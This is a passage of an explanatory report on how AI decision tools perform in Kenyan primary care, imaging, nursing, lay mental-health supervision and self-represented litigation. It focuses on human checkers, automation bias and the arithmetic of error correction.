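The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. It rated 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 (about 4 percent) unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. This is a good record, but red alerts alone aren't enough to calculate the tool's overall error rate, because they leave out the cases in which the AI showed green and the officer was making a mistake.

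Officers followed the advice fully in 195 of these cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the officer's decision about the alert justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716 (71.6 percent). Ignoring good advice explains only some of these 716. Even if the panel had faulted every officer who followed an alert fully or ignored it, that would account for only 427 unjustified decisions, so at least 289 must have come from officers who followed the advice in part.

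Why officers did this is unclear. Timing may be one reason. While designing the tool, Penda's staff found that officers had trouble acting on an alert once they had explained the plan to the patient, so they moved the alerts earlier. Some patients may also have refused a test or been unable to pay for it, and a physician reading the record later might not know. A more accurate model would not have helped much in these cases, because the advice was usually sound already. Trained specialists also have trouble using AI advice. Autor cites an experiment in which radiologists gained nothing from AI help, partly because they overrode its confident predictions and deferred to its uncertain ones.

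### Fewer errors, but no clear gain for patients

An earlier study at the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), reported more impressive results. It compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians rated the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 32 percent fewer history-taking errors, 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The team came from Penda, which built the tool, and OpenAI, which made the model, so both companies had an interest in the result. The later trial was more independent. The Gates Foundation paid for it and OpenAI had no role in the design or analysis, although OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice, and two of the researchers held Penda stock options.

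The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In both, physicians judged the records to be better when clinicians used AI, and neither study found a significant difference in how patients fared. In the earlier one, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said on a follow-up call that they were not feeling better, against 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Uptake may also have differed. Korom and colleagues found that the tool's effect grew after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use it, whereas the trial included no such encouragement.

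Errors are also far more common than bad outcomes. The figures from Korom and colleagues imply that clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half, yet in the trial, treatment failed for only about 2 percent of patients. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, told the University of Birmingham that many common illnesses clear up without much care, so even large improvements in reasoning may change outcomes only slightly.

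The errors may still cause harm. Two weeks is too short to see the damage from untreated high blood pressure, and unnecessary antibiotics lead to resistant infections in other people. A drop in diagnostic errors is good evidence that clinicians are doing better work but weaker evidence that their patients are healthier, which nobody has yet shown at Penda.

### Scans by people with an hour's training

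Medical imaging provides the most direct evidence on whether a less-trained worker can match a specialist. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (Wadie, Zakher and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies of AI that reads images taken at the bedside, in a village or in a small clinic. The images included ultrasound scans, chest x-rays and photographs of the eye. In 13 of the studies, nurses, technicians, medical students or family doctors took on a specialist's task. The reviewers judged their performance comparable to specialists' in eight of the 13, above a preset standard in four, and short of the mark in one. The median training time was one hour in the six studies that reported it.

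If these results held up, they would be a strong argument for shifting the work to less-trained workers. The software does most of the interpretation, and the worker mainly has to take a usable picture. In a well-conducted study in Zambia, the AI caught 87 percent of tuberculosis cases on chest x-rays, while ten radiologists caught 76 percent on average. The AI also raised more false alarms, correctly clearing 70 percent of people without the disease, compared with 82 percent for the radiologists. Where radiologists are scarce, catching more cases may be worth the extra false alarms.

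But the evidence is poor. Wadie and colleagues rated 14 of the 20 studies at high or very high risk of bias, and none of the 20 measured whether patients ended up healthier. The most common flaw was that researchers did not give everyone the definitive test, and sometimes gave it only to people the AI had flagged. Testing only those people reveals the false alarms but not the cases the AI missed.

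Some of the perfect scores come from tiny samples. In *Palpable Breast Lump Triage by Minimally Trained Operators in Mexico*, three health workers who were not radiologists scanned 32 women with breast lumps, and the software sorted every lump correctly. Only two of the lumps were cancers, and software that misses half of all cancers would still have a one-in-four chance of catching both.

The AI's accuracy also depends on image quality. In a larger Mexican study, which Wadie and colleagues also cover, radiologists took ultrasound images of breast lumps with standard equipment, and the AI caught 95 percent of the cancers and cleared 79 percent of the harmless lumps. When research coordinators with 30 minutes' training took the images with portable devices, those figures fell to 86 and 33 percent, so two-thirds of the women with harmless lumps would have gone on to more tests.

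### How a hip study got a perfect score

A Canadian study in the review shows how a perfect score can mislead. Hip dysplasia, a malformed hip joint in babies, can cause early arthritis unless doctors treat it in infancy. Ultrasound can find it, but most health systems cannot afford to have specialists scan every baby. Jaremko, Hareendranathan and colleagues (2023), in *AI aided workflow for hip dysplasia screening using ultrasound*, had nurses and family doctors at three clinics scan babies with a handheld probe at routine checkups. The nurses and doctors trained with a video, slides, a demonstration and a few days of supervised scanning. An app captured suitable images as the probe moved and classified the hip as healthy, in need of follow-up, or too poorly scanned to judge.

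Of 306 babies, 18 could not be scanned, usually because they were too big or would not lie still. The app classified 244 as normal, and they had no further imaging. Twelve scans were too poor to use, and all of those babies were normal on a repeat. The app flagged the remaining 32, and a second scan at the clinic cleared 26 of them. The clinics referred the other six to a specialist clinic, which treated them all for dysplasia. Four of them had no known risk factors, so their dysplasia might have been missed without the program.

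Jaremko and colleagues report 100 percent specificity, but that figure is the share of final referrals that were correct, six out of six. Specificity is the share of healthy babies whom a test correctly clears, and the app wrongly flagged 26 healthy babies on the first scan. The six correct referrals also don't show whether the app missed dysplasia in any of the 244 babies who went home. About 1 to 3 percent of infants have the condition, which would mean three to nine babies in a group this size. Finding six is reassuring, but the app could still have missed three.

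The skill of the person scanning still mattered. At first, 30 to 40 percent of the nurses' scans needed a repeat, compared with 20 percent of the physicians'. The rate settled near 14 percent after about 60 babies per clinic. An ultrasound specialist helped with the repeat scans when one was available, so the clinics still had some expert help.

Even if the nurses had matched specialists exactly, the babies might not have benefited, because matching an expert at a task helps patients only if the expert's work helps them. *The role of social, demographic and territorial factors*, a study of late diagnosis in Kazakhstan, cites a Cochrane review that found no improvement in late diagnoses or surgery from ultrasound screening, whether of all babies or only those at higher risk.

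### No training at all

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) is a good test of Autor's prediction about untrained people. The researchers gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them to imagine being the patient at home. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from staying home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that someone in that situation should consider. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

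When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the answers included a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 percent. People without AI chose the right action about as often and were better at naming conditions.

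Bean and colleagues read the conversations and found that people often left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with only part of the relevant information, and in nine of those the person never supplied the rest. As a result, a relevant condition came up in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations, depending on the model. People also had trouble using the answers. The models offered about two possible conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and people were barely better than chance at picking the right ones. Some asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers.

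The comparison between the model and the person is therefore not quite fair. The model working alone received a scenario in which a doctor had already set out the symptoms. Doctors learn to draw those facts out of patients, who often do not know which ones matter. Much of the gap between 95 percent and 34 percent comes from skills that a nurse or clinical officer has at least begun to learn. Bean and colleagues did not test nurses, so they cannot show how much of the gap some training would close.

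Standard tests did not predict these problems. The models usually passed medical licensing exam questions on the same conditions, sometimes scoring above 80 percent where the people using them scored below 20. When the researchers replaced the human participants with AI-simulated patients, these named a relevant condition 61 percent of the time, far more often than the real participants did. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, argued in an announcement by the University of Oxford (2026) that AI health tools need trials with real users, just as new drugs do.

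### Would newer models change this?

Bean and colleagues collected their data in late 2024, and the Kenyan trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025. AI companies have since released much more capable models. Some of the failures also look fixable. A model that asked more questions before answering would recover some of the missing symptoms, and a shorter, better-ordered list of conditions would be easier to choose from. Researchers have begun testing more recent systems with real patients, for instance in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), set in a primary care clinic. A feasibility study comes before any trial of whether patients fare better.

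Better models will not automatically fix the rest. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because slower models that reason at length would have given their advice after the officer had decided. A stronger model would probably bring the share of unsafe alerts below 4 percent, but the officers in Kenya mostly had good advice already and used only part of it. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but they say it is unclear whether people who use them will do any better.

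### The rare dangerous case

Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but AI Consult showed a yellow alert advising her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened and heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said.

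This is the best thing an AI adviser could do, and it fits Autor's argument closely. The software flagged the number, but it took someone with a stethoscope and enough training to know what the sound meant. A parent with the same alert on a phone could have done little except find a clinician. Still, this is one story, and Njeri also said the advice was helpful only about half the time.

No study described here can show how often this happens. Suppose a dangerous condition affects one patient in 2,000, and the AI raises the share that officers catch from half to three-quarters. The 4,693 patients in the trial's AI group would include two or three such cases, so the AI might have helped officers catch one more. A trial of that size could not detect this benefit, or the harm if the AI made officers miss one more. Studies of average accuracy have the same weakness, including those that counted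 two breast cancers or six hips.

A case from Bean and colleagues illustrates the danger. Two participants wrote very similar messages describing the symptoms of bleeding around the brain, which causes a sudden and very severe headache. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. A clinical officer who knows what such a headache can mean has a reason to reject the second answer, but the person with the headache may not.

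## Who notices when the AI is wrong?

A clinical officer who rejects dangerous AI advice about a headache is acting as a checker, and many plans for using AI safely depend on such a checker. The American Nurses Association wants nurses to have final authority over every care decision that involves AI, according to *ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (Pennic, 2026). How much safety this adds depends on how many of the AI's mistakes the checker catches and, though this is easier to overlook, how many of its correct answers the checker changes to wrong ones.

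### The arithmetic of checking

Let p be the share of cases that the AI gets wrong. The catch rate, c, is the share of those errors that the checker notices and corrects. The false-override rate, f, is the share of the AI's correct answers that the checker replaces with wrong ones. After the check, the share of cases that are still wrong is:

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

The term before the plus sign counts the AI's errors that the checker missed, and the term after it counts errors that the checker introduced.

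Suppose the AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases and the checker spoils 2 percent of its correct answers. These numbers are only illustrative. For 100 patients they give:

| | AI errors that remain | Errors the checker adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Checker who catches 60 percent | 2.0 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Checker who catches 20 percent | 4.0 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The weak checker removes one error and adds almost two, so the patients would have done better without the check. A check reduces the number of errors only if c, the share of the AI's errors that the checker corrects, is greater than f(1 − p)/p, where f is the share of correct answers that the checker wrongly changes and p is the AI's error rate. Here, that threshold is 0.38.

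That threshold rises as the AI improves. If the AI is wrong in 1 case out of 100 and the checker spoils 2 percent of correct answers, the checker will remove at most one error per 100 cases and add almost two. The formula gives a threshold of 1.98, which no checker can reach because a catch rate cannot exceed 1.

The result changes if some errors do more harm than others. Suppose the AI's typical error is a missed heart attack, and that this is ten times as bad as the checker's typical false override, an unnecessary blood test. Harm is then 50 units per 100 patients with no check and 41.9 with the weak checker. The threshold drops to 0.038, or about 0.2 for the AI that is wrong only 1 percent of the time. If instead a false override is three times as bad as an AI error, perhaps because it stops a drug that the patient needs, the threshold at p = 5 percent rises to 1.14, and even the good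 checker does net harm.

Checking only the risky cases can work better than checking everything. Suppose the AI makes five errors in 100 patients, and three of them fall among ten unusual patients. If the good checker looks only at those ten, about 3.3 errors remain, compared with 3.9 when the same person checks all 100. This requires someone to know in advance which patients are unusual.

### Checkers who know less than the AI

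The formula also shows why a less-credentialed worker can struggle as a checker. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) models clinicians who follow the AI at a fixed rate, whether it is right or wrong, and otherwise use their own judgment. A nurse who would be right in 90 percent of cases alone, and who follows the AI 80 percent of the time, would catch 18 percent of its errors, because she uses her own judgment in 20 percent of cases and is right in 90 percent of those. She would also replace 2 percent of the AI's correct answers with wrong ones. These rates are almost the same as those of the weak checker in the table.

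In this model, a check helps only if the checker, working alone, makes fewer mistakes than the AI. A less accurate worker can still improve on the AI, but only by disagreeing with it more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

People are not naturally good at noticing when an AI is wrong. Tajima reanalyzed data from Lu and Yin, who had online workers use an AI to predict whether speed daters would want to meet again. The workers barely adjusted to a large difference in the AI's accuracy. Their final answers matched the AI's in 64 percent of cases when it was right half the time, and in 66 percent when it was right 80 percent of the time. Tajima also estimates that inexperienced nurses facing complex cases would need an AI that is right at least 89 percent of the time to keep errors below 10 percent. That figure depends on the speed-dating data and on assumed values for experience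 and difficulty, so it should not serve as a safety standard.

### Mammograms with wrong advice

Researchers can measure a catch rate directly by deliberately giving people wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each image came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, though no such product existed. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

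*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that when the AI's suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists still chose the right grade 19.8 percent of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8 percent, and very experienced ones 45.5 percent. When the suggestion was right, each group graded about 80 percent of the images correctly.

The most experienced radiologists caught wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced. But every group also appears to have overridden correct suggestions about a fifth of the time. Accepting every suggestion from the supposed AI would have produced 12 wrong grades on the 40 test images. At the published rates, an inexperienced radiologist using it would get about 15 wrong, a moderately experienced one about 14, and a very experienced one 11 or 12, about the same as accepting every suggestion.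 Some of the overrides may have been reasonable, since radiologists often disagree about these grades.

*Automation bias in action*, a newer experiment by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tested what happens when the AI fails to flag a cancer. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, assessed 60 mammography cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. The cases included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The typical reader found 71 percent of those cancers without AI and 39 percent with it. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, covers the full results, published in July 2026.

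These readers had already shown that they could find most of the missed cancers. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these images when the AI was present. The differences were small, so some readers may have looked at the right spot and discounted it because the tool had not marked it.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls such a miss an error of omission, where a person overlooks a problem that the system did not flag. In an error of commission, the person follows the system's wrong advice. The mammogram readers handled the tool's false alarms much better than its omissions. On healthy images that the tool had marked, they correctly cleared 39 percent with the AI and 21 percent without it. A checker who questions only the AI's warnings will miss its omissions, which are more dangerous. In Kenya, the corresponding risk is that AI Consult shows a green signal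 when the clinical officer is making a mistake.

### Can training fix this?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what chatbots can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the answers critically. Between June and August 2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly gave half of them suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, a medical journal's summary service, about 70 percent of the physicians in each group consulted the chatbot.

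Physicians offered sound AI suggestions put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for those offered some flawed ones. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases where its advice was sound, it was right on only about 62 percent of the cases with planted errors. Some of those physicians had not looked at the advice, so the rate was probably lower among those who had.

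Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether the course raised the catch rate. It shows only that physicians still missed many errors after 20 hours of training. The mammography studies did not test training in the use of AI either. The editorials that accompanied the 2026 study and the American Nurses Association's call for every nurse to learn about AI both treat education as a remedy, but its effect on the catch rate is still unmeasured. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from AI when they are trained to use it, but using good advice to diagnose better is a different skill from spotting bad advice.

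There is better evidence that clinical experience helps people notice AI errors. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, the gap between the least and most experienced radiologists was about 26 percentage points. Tajima cites a study by Kücking and colleagues in which 223 physicians and nurses judged wounds with an AI's help. Those with longer work experience were less likely to follow wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. These findings don't prove that experience alone makes the difference, because researchers cannot randomly assign experience. They are still the best evidence that professional training helps people check AI, and they weigh against plans that give the checking to people with less training.

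Explanations have not reliably protected clinicians from wrong AI advice. In a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarized in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports a similar result from a remote monitoring exercise in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses rated their concern about 10 patients. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 percent, while the most misleading ones degraded it by more than 100 percent. Some participants also saw notes on the relevant patient data, which did not support the AI's wrong predictions, but the notes made little difference. Co-author Mike Rayo said a solid red bar showing the AI's prediction "swept everything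 else away."

According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. That condition is hard to meet in medicine, where checking a diagnosis may require the same examination as making it.

### When the AI is right more often than its checker

In some of these experiments, half of the AI's advice is wrong, but in everyday use wrong advice may be rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a more realistic test, a randomized trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue samples with and without an AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 diagnoses they made with its help, or 2.3 percent. The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of those 120 (21.7 percent) and gave the same wrong answer as the AI in 93.

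That catch rate is about as low as the inexperienced radiologists', but automation bias explains little of it. In 81 of the 93 cases, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, a pathologist abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one. Over the whole trial, pathologists were wrong without the AI but right with it in 477 cases. People and AI often fail on the same hard cases, so a person can be a poor safeguard even without trusting the AI too much.

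The same counts allow a rough estimate of false overrides. With the AI's help, the pathologists were right 4,804 times and wrong about 460 times. The AI was also wrong in no more than 94 of those 460 cases. In the remaining 366 or so, the AI showed the right diagnosis and the pathologist chose another, which puts the false-override rate near 7 percent. The AI alone would have made about a quarter as many errors as the pathologists checking it. Even if they had caught all 120 of its errors, their false overrides would have outnumbered those catches.

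This trial is not enough reason for hospitals to dispense with the pathologist, because the paper that reports it also introduces the AI, and a model can do worse on samples from a hospital with different equipment or patients. But the trial does undermine the assumption that a human check always adds safety. Goh and colleagues found a similar problem in a trial that *AI Consilium* describes. GPT-4 did well on diagnostic cases by itself, yet physicians who could use it did not do significantly better than physicians with conventional resources.

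### Time, volume and easy checks

Checking works well when the checker already knows the right answer. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. A doctor correcting such a note was in the room and remembers what the patient said. Omissions are still hard to spot, because the doctor has to notice that something is missing.

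Checking AI output also takes time. In one simulation covered by the same review, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, or almost two hours a day for a doctor who sees 25 patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians nearly always had to edit AI-drafted replies to patients before sending them, and that the drafts did not consistently save time. Buyers of these tools usually want to save time, so they have a reason to expect quick checks.

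Some users check the AI's work. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British family doctors who used AI to write up their consultations. Forty-four percent said they found errors in 10 to 30 percent of the documentation, and 41 percent said they corrected nearly all of the documentation. Another 16 percent said they corrected a tenth of it or less. That last group may have had better software or simpler patients, or they may have missed errors. We can't tell which from a survey, because doctors can't report errors they didn't notice.

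*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested the effects of time pressure in an experiment with pathologists using AI. The AI improved their performance overall, but in 7 percent of cases its wrong advice led them to reverse a correct assessment. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent but seemed to make them more severe. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a checker's confidence is not good evidence that the check was thorough.

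The effect of fatigue is harder to assess because these experiments varied the advice, the time limit or the reader's experience, but not how tired the reader was. A participant who knows that researchers are watching is probably more alert than a nurse in the eleventh hour of a night shift. If so, the catch rates from experiments are more likely to be too high than too low. However, nurses could catch more errors with real patients than with written cases, because they have more at stake and can see and touch the patient.

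### What nurses say

In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, describes an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. An AI alert had flagged possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the hospital's protocol called for intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, which meant that her kidneys were failing and the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert, but he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

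Hart noticed the problem because he had examined the patient and knew what the catheter meant, but that was not enough to stop the treatment. A protocol had turned the alert into an order, and it took a doctor, who was licensed to prescribe something different, to change it. An error that a nurse notices but cannot correct can still reach the patient, so the catch rate depends on the checker's authority as well as skill.

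Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, told the magazine that a chest sensor sent vague alerts about vital signs and that nurses noticed trouble in the sickest patients faster than the device did. The hospital dropped the sensor after a pilot, saying its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente, estimated that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy required nurses to assess every alert, which took them away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that its tools support clinicians' decisions and that it tests and monitors them rigorously.

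False alarms can be as damaging as missed ones. A nurse who answers ten alerts and finds nothing in five of them has a reason to answer the eleventh more slowly. According to *Trusting the Tool*, a standard finding about automation is that false alarms often cause people to stop using a system, including when it is right.

These accounts have serious limits. People remember overriding a machine and being right, and have less reason to tell a reporter about the times they were wrong. Beebe was a union representative, and her union was in a wider dispute with hospitals over staffing and AI. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes "Susan", a composite nurse based on focus groups, who spends much of a 12-hour shift looking for errors in AI-written charts and orders. The report comes from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. It is good evidence of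 how nurses experience this work, but it does not measure what share of AI errors they catch.

A nurse in *The Double-Edged Sword Effect of AI Application Among Clinical Nurses* described reassessing the AI's conclusions whenever they contradicted "my foundational knowledge". This habit is sensible, but it depends on the nurse having that knowledge and offers no protection when the AI's error sounds plausible. Alanazi, Tawfik and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive care nurses in Egypt for *Nurses' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence*. The nurses saw benefits from AI alerts but worried about relying on them too much. The researchers had no logs of what the systems had advised or what the nurses did. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Developing a Future‐Ready Nursing Workforce* (Shaleah, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) found 38 studies of AI and nursing, only two of which were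 randomized or close to it.

Wells and Park write that hospitals also often expect nurses to use untested tools without guidance on who is responsible when one makes an error. According to Pennic, the American Nurses Association's report describes an "accountability vacuum" among the nurse, the hospital and the developer, and warns that nurses' licenses may be at risk. Unclear responsibility could affect safety as well as fairness. In the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch says that people who feel accountable for their own decisions may be less prone to automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists accountability among the factors that seem to affect the strength of the bias. If that is right, the risk of losing a license is part of what makes its holder a better checker. But holding nurses responsible for the AI's errors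 punishes them without making patients safer if they lack the time or authority to correct those errors.

### Should the human or the AI go first?

So far the AI has mostly proposed an answer for a human to check. The human can instead decide first and have the AI look for mistakes. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. A nurse who has already written down "possible bleed" has something to compare with the AI's "migraine".

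When an AI reviews a clinician's decisions, the weak point becomes the clinician's willingness to accept a correction. Suppose a nurse working alone is wrong in 10 cases out of 100. An AI reviewer flags eight of her ten errors and, by mistake, five of her 90 correct decisions. If she corrects half of the flagged errors and wrongly changes one correct decision, seven errors remain. If she corrects only a fifth of the flagged errors and still makes that one wrong change, 9.4 remain on average. The Kenyan officers, whose tool worked roughly this way, fully followed about a fifth of the red alerts, although most of the alerts were sound.

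If the AI misses one of her errors, she is no worse off than without it, as long as having it does not make her less careful. The drop in cancer detection among the NHS readers suggests that people may become less careful. Deciding before seeing the AI's advice does not fully protect a correct judgment either. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathologists made their own assessments first, and the AI's wrong advice still changed some of them.

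In a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarizes, clinicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Clinicians working with the AI did not automatically outperform the AI alone. These results describe overall performance, and clinicians could improve equally on average with either order but still catch fewer of the AI's errors in one of them.

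Letting the AI go first is cheaper. If a human decides every case before the AI does, they do as much work as before, so the hospital gains quality but saves no staff time. If the AI drafts and the human approves, the hospital can give each nurse more cases, and each extra case leaves less time for checking. Having the human go first also keeps them practicing the skill, which may affect how well they can check in later years. But if the AI is clearly more accurate than the worker, treating its answer as only a second opinion will waste some of that accuracy. For an inexperienced worker on a hard case, that loss could be worse than the harm from automation bias.

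### An AI that listens to lay therapists

A Kenyan program has tried using AI to check human work where there were too few experts to do so. *Automated Fidelity Monitoring of Lay-Delivered Mental Health Interventions Using Large Language Models* (Lilan, Mochama and colleagues, 2026) describes the Shamiri program, which offers secondary school students four weeks of group sessions to reduce depression and anxiety. Kenya has about two mental health specialists per 100,000 people, so lay providers aged 18 to 24 lead the sessions after two days' training. Earlier randomized trials found that the program reduced students' symptoms for at least seven months.

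Each provider has a supervisor with at least a bachelor's degree in psychology and registration with the national board for counselors and psychologists. One supervisor oversees about ten providers and meets them for an hour a week. Serious cases go to licensed clinicians. This is close to what WHO recommended for task shifting. But supervisors do not have time to listen to whole sessions, so they depend on what providers choose to tell them, and a provider who leaves out part of the program may not realize it.

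The program's AI tool, shamiriAI, transcribes recorded sessions in which speakers move between English, Kiswahili and Sheng, a Kenyan street language, and removes names and places. A language model then rates each session on six qualities, such as clarity, skill and whether the provider covered the required content, and writes a report. The report goes only to the supervisor, who decides what to raise with the provider, so a trained person can catch errors before they affect anyone.

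Lilan and colleagues compared the AI's ratings with those of human supervisors for 52 sessions at six schools in 2025. The transcripts had about one error for every three words, though they kept much of the meaning. On a scale of 1 to 7, the AI's ratings averaged 5.14 and the supervisors' averaged 5.93. The AI's ratings were especially low, compared with the supervisors', on whether providers had covered the required content.

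The AI's agreement with the supervisors depended on how it was measured. On a measure that gives credit for close ratings, agreement on three of the six qualities was 0.69 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect, which was higher than the supervisors' agreement with each other (0.42 to 0.60). On a measure of whether two raters distinguish the same strong and weak sessions, agreement was close to none (−0.06 to 0.20). The results probably differed because supervisors gave most sessions high marks. Two raters who give nearly every session a five or a six will be close on almost all of them, even if they disagree completely about which ones were poor.

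The second measure is more worrying because the purpose of supervision is to find the poor sessions. It is also a harsh test when few sessions are poor, and since the supervisors disagreed among themselves, some of the low marks the AI gave may have been deserved. For now, the tool's chief benefit is that supervisors can learn something about sessions that no trained person would otherwise have heard. But it could wrongly report missing content so often that supervisors learn to ignore it, as Mitchell's colleagues learned to distrust their alarms.

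The researchers, most of whom work for the institute that runs the program, plan a randomized trial of whether this kind of supervision improves providers' skills or students' mental health. They could also measure how often supervisors catch poor sessions, with and without the AI, by adding recordings in which a provider deliberately leaves out a required part or ignores a student's distress.

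## What happens in law when people without lawyers rely on AI?

The lay therapists in Kenya have a registered supervisor who can step in, but an American who sues someone with a chatbot's help does not. The law allows people to sue this way, although it bars almost everyone except lawyers from giving the same help.

### The rule and its exemption

US states forbid people without a law license from practicing law for others. Illinois's Attorney Act requires a license from the state supreme court, and anyone who practices without one is guilty of contempt of court. The insurer Nippon Life (2026) is suing the AI company OpenAI under this act, and its complaint quotes a 1933 ruling that defines practice broadly. The definition covers preparing court papers and legal documents of all kinds, and "all advice to clients" on legal matters.

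People who represent themselves in court do not need a law license. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) traces this right in federal court to a 1789 law. But the exemption covers only a person's own case. A friend without a license who wrote someone's court papers would clearly break the law, according to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026).

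The rule has two justifications. The first is protecting clients. In an 1841 case about a court paper signed by an unlicensed agent, the Illinois Supreme Court described the license requirement as protection against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". The second is protecting lawyers' business. Many states once let almost anyone practice, and Indiana's 1851 constitution gave the privilege to every voter. In the late 1800s companies began doing legal work without lawyers, and Kalish describes them as new and more powerful competitors. Illinois banned corporations from practicing law in 1917.

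As with the midwife laws, a self-interested motive does not make the rule useless, but the rule does little for people who cannot afford a lawyer.

### More people are suing on their own

American courts call people without lawyers "pro se" litigants. Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million non-prisoner federal civil cases. For about two decades, roughly 11 percent of the cases involved self-represented people. That share rose to 14.5 percent in fiscal 2024 and 16.8 percent in fiscal 2025. The number of these cases averaged 23,210 a year before 2023 and reached 41,490 in fiscal 2025. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports another 29,323 for 2026 as of May.

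The growth came from people starting lawsuits. It was concentrated in civil rights, consumer credit, foreclosure and similar cases, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened. Patent and securities cases hardly changed.

Chatbots are an obvious explanation for the rise in self-representation, but everyone got access at once, so no group was entirely unaffected. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) uses prisoners as a comparison group because few of them can use a chatbot. Across 89 federal districts, self-representation rose 6.6 percentage points more among other litigants than among prisoners by fiscal 2025, or 5.7 points after allowing for an earlier upward trend. The three researchers work for micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI, but their court results do not depend on those tests.

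Prisoners are also sheltered from many other changes since 2022. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy overlooked household debt, which had grown to $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and the retreat of federal agencies that used to sue on behalf of consumers. Self-represented filings also rose during the Great Recession, long before chatbots.

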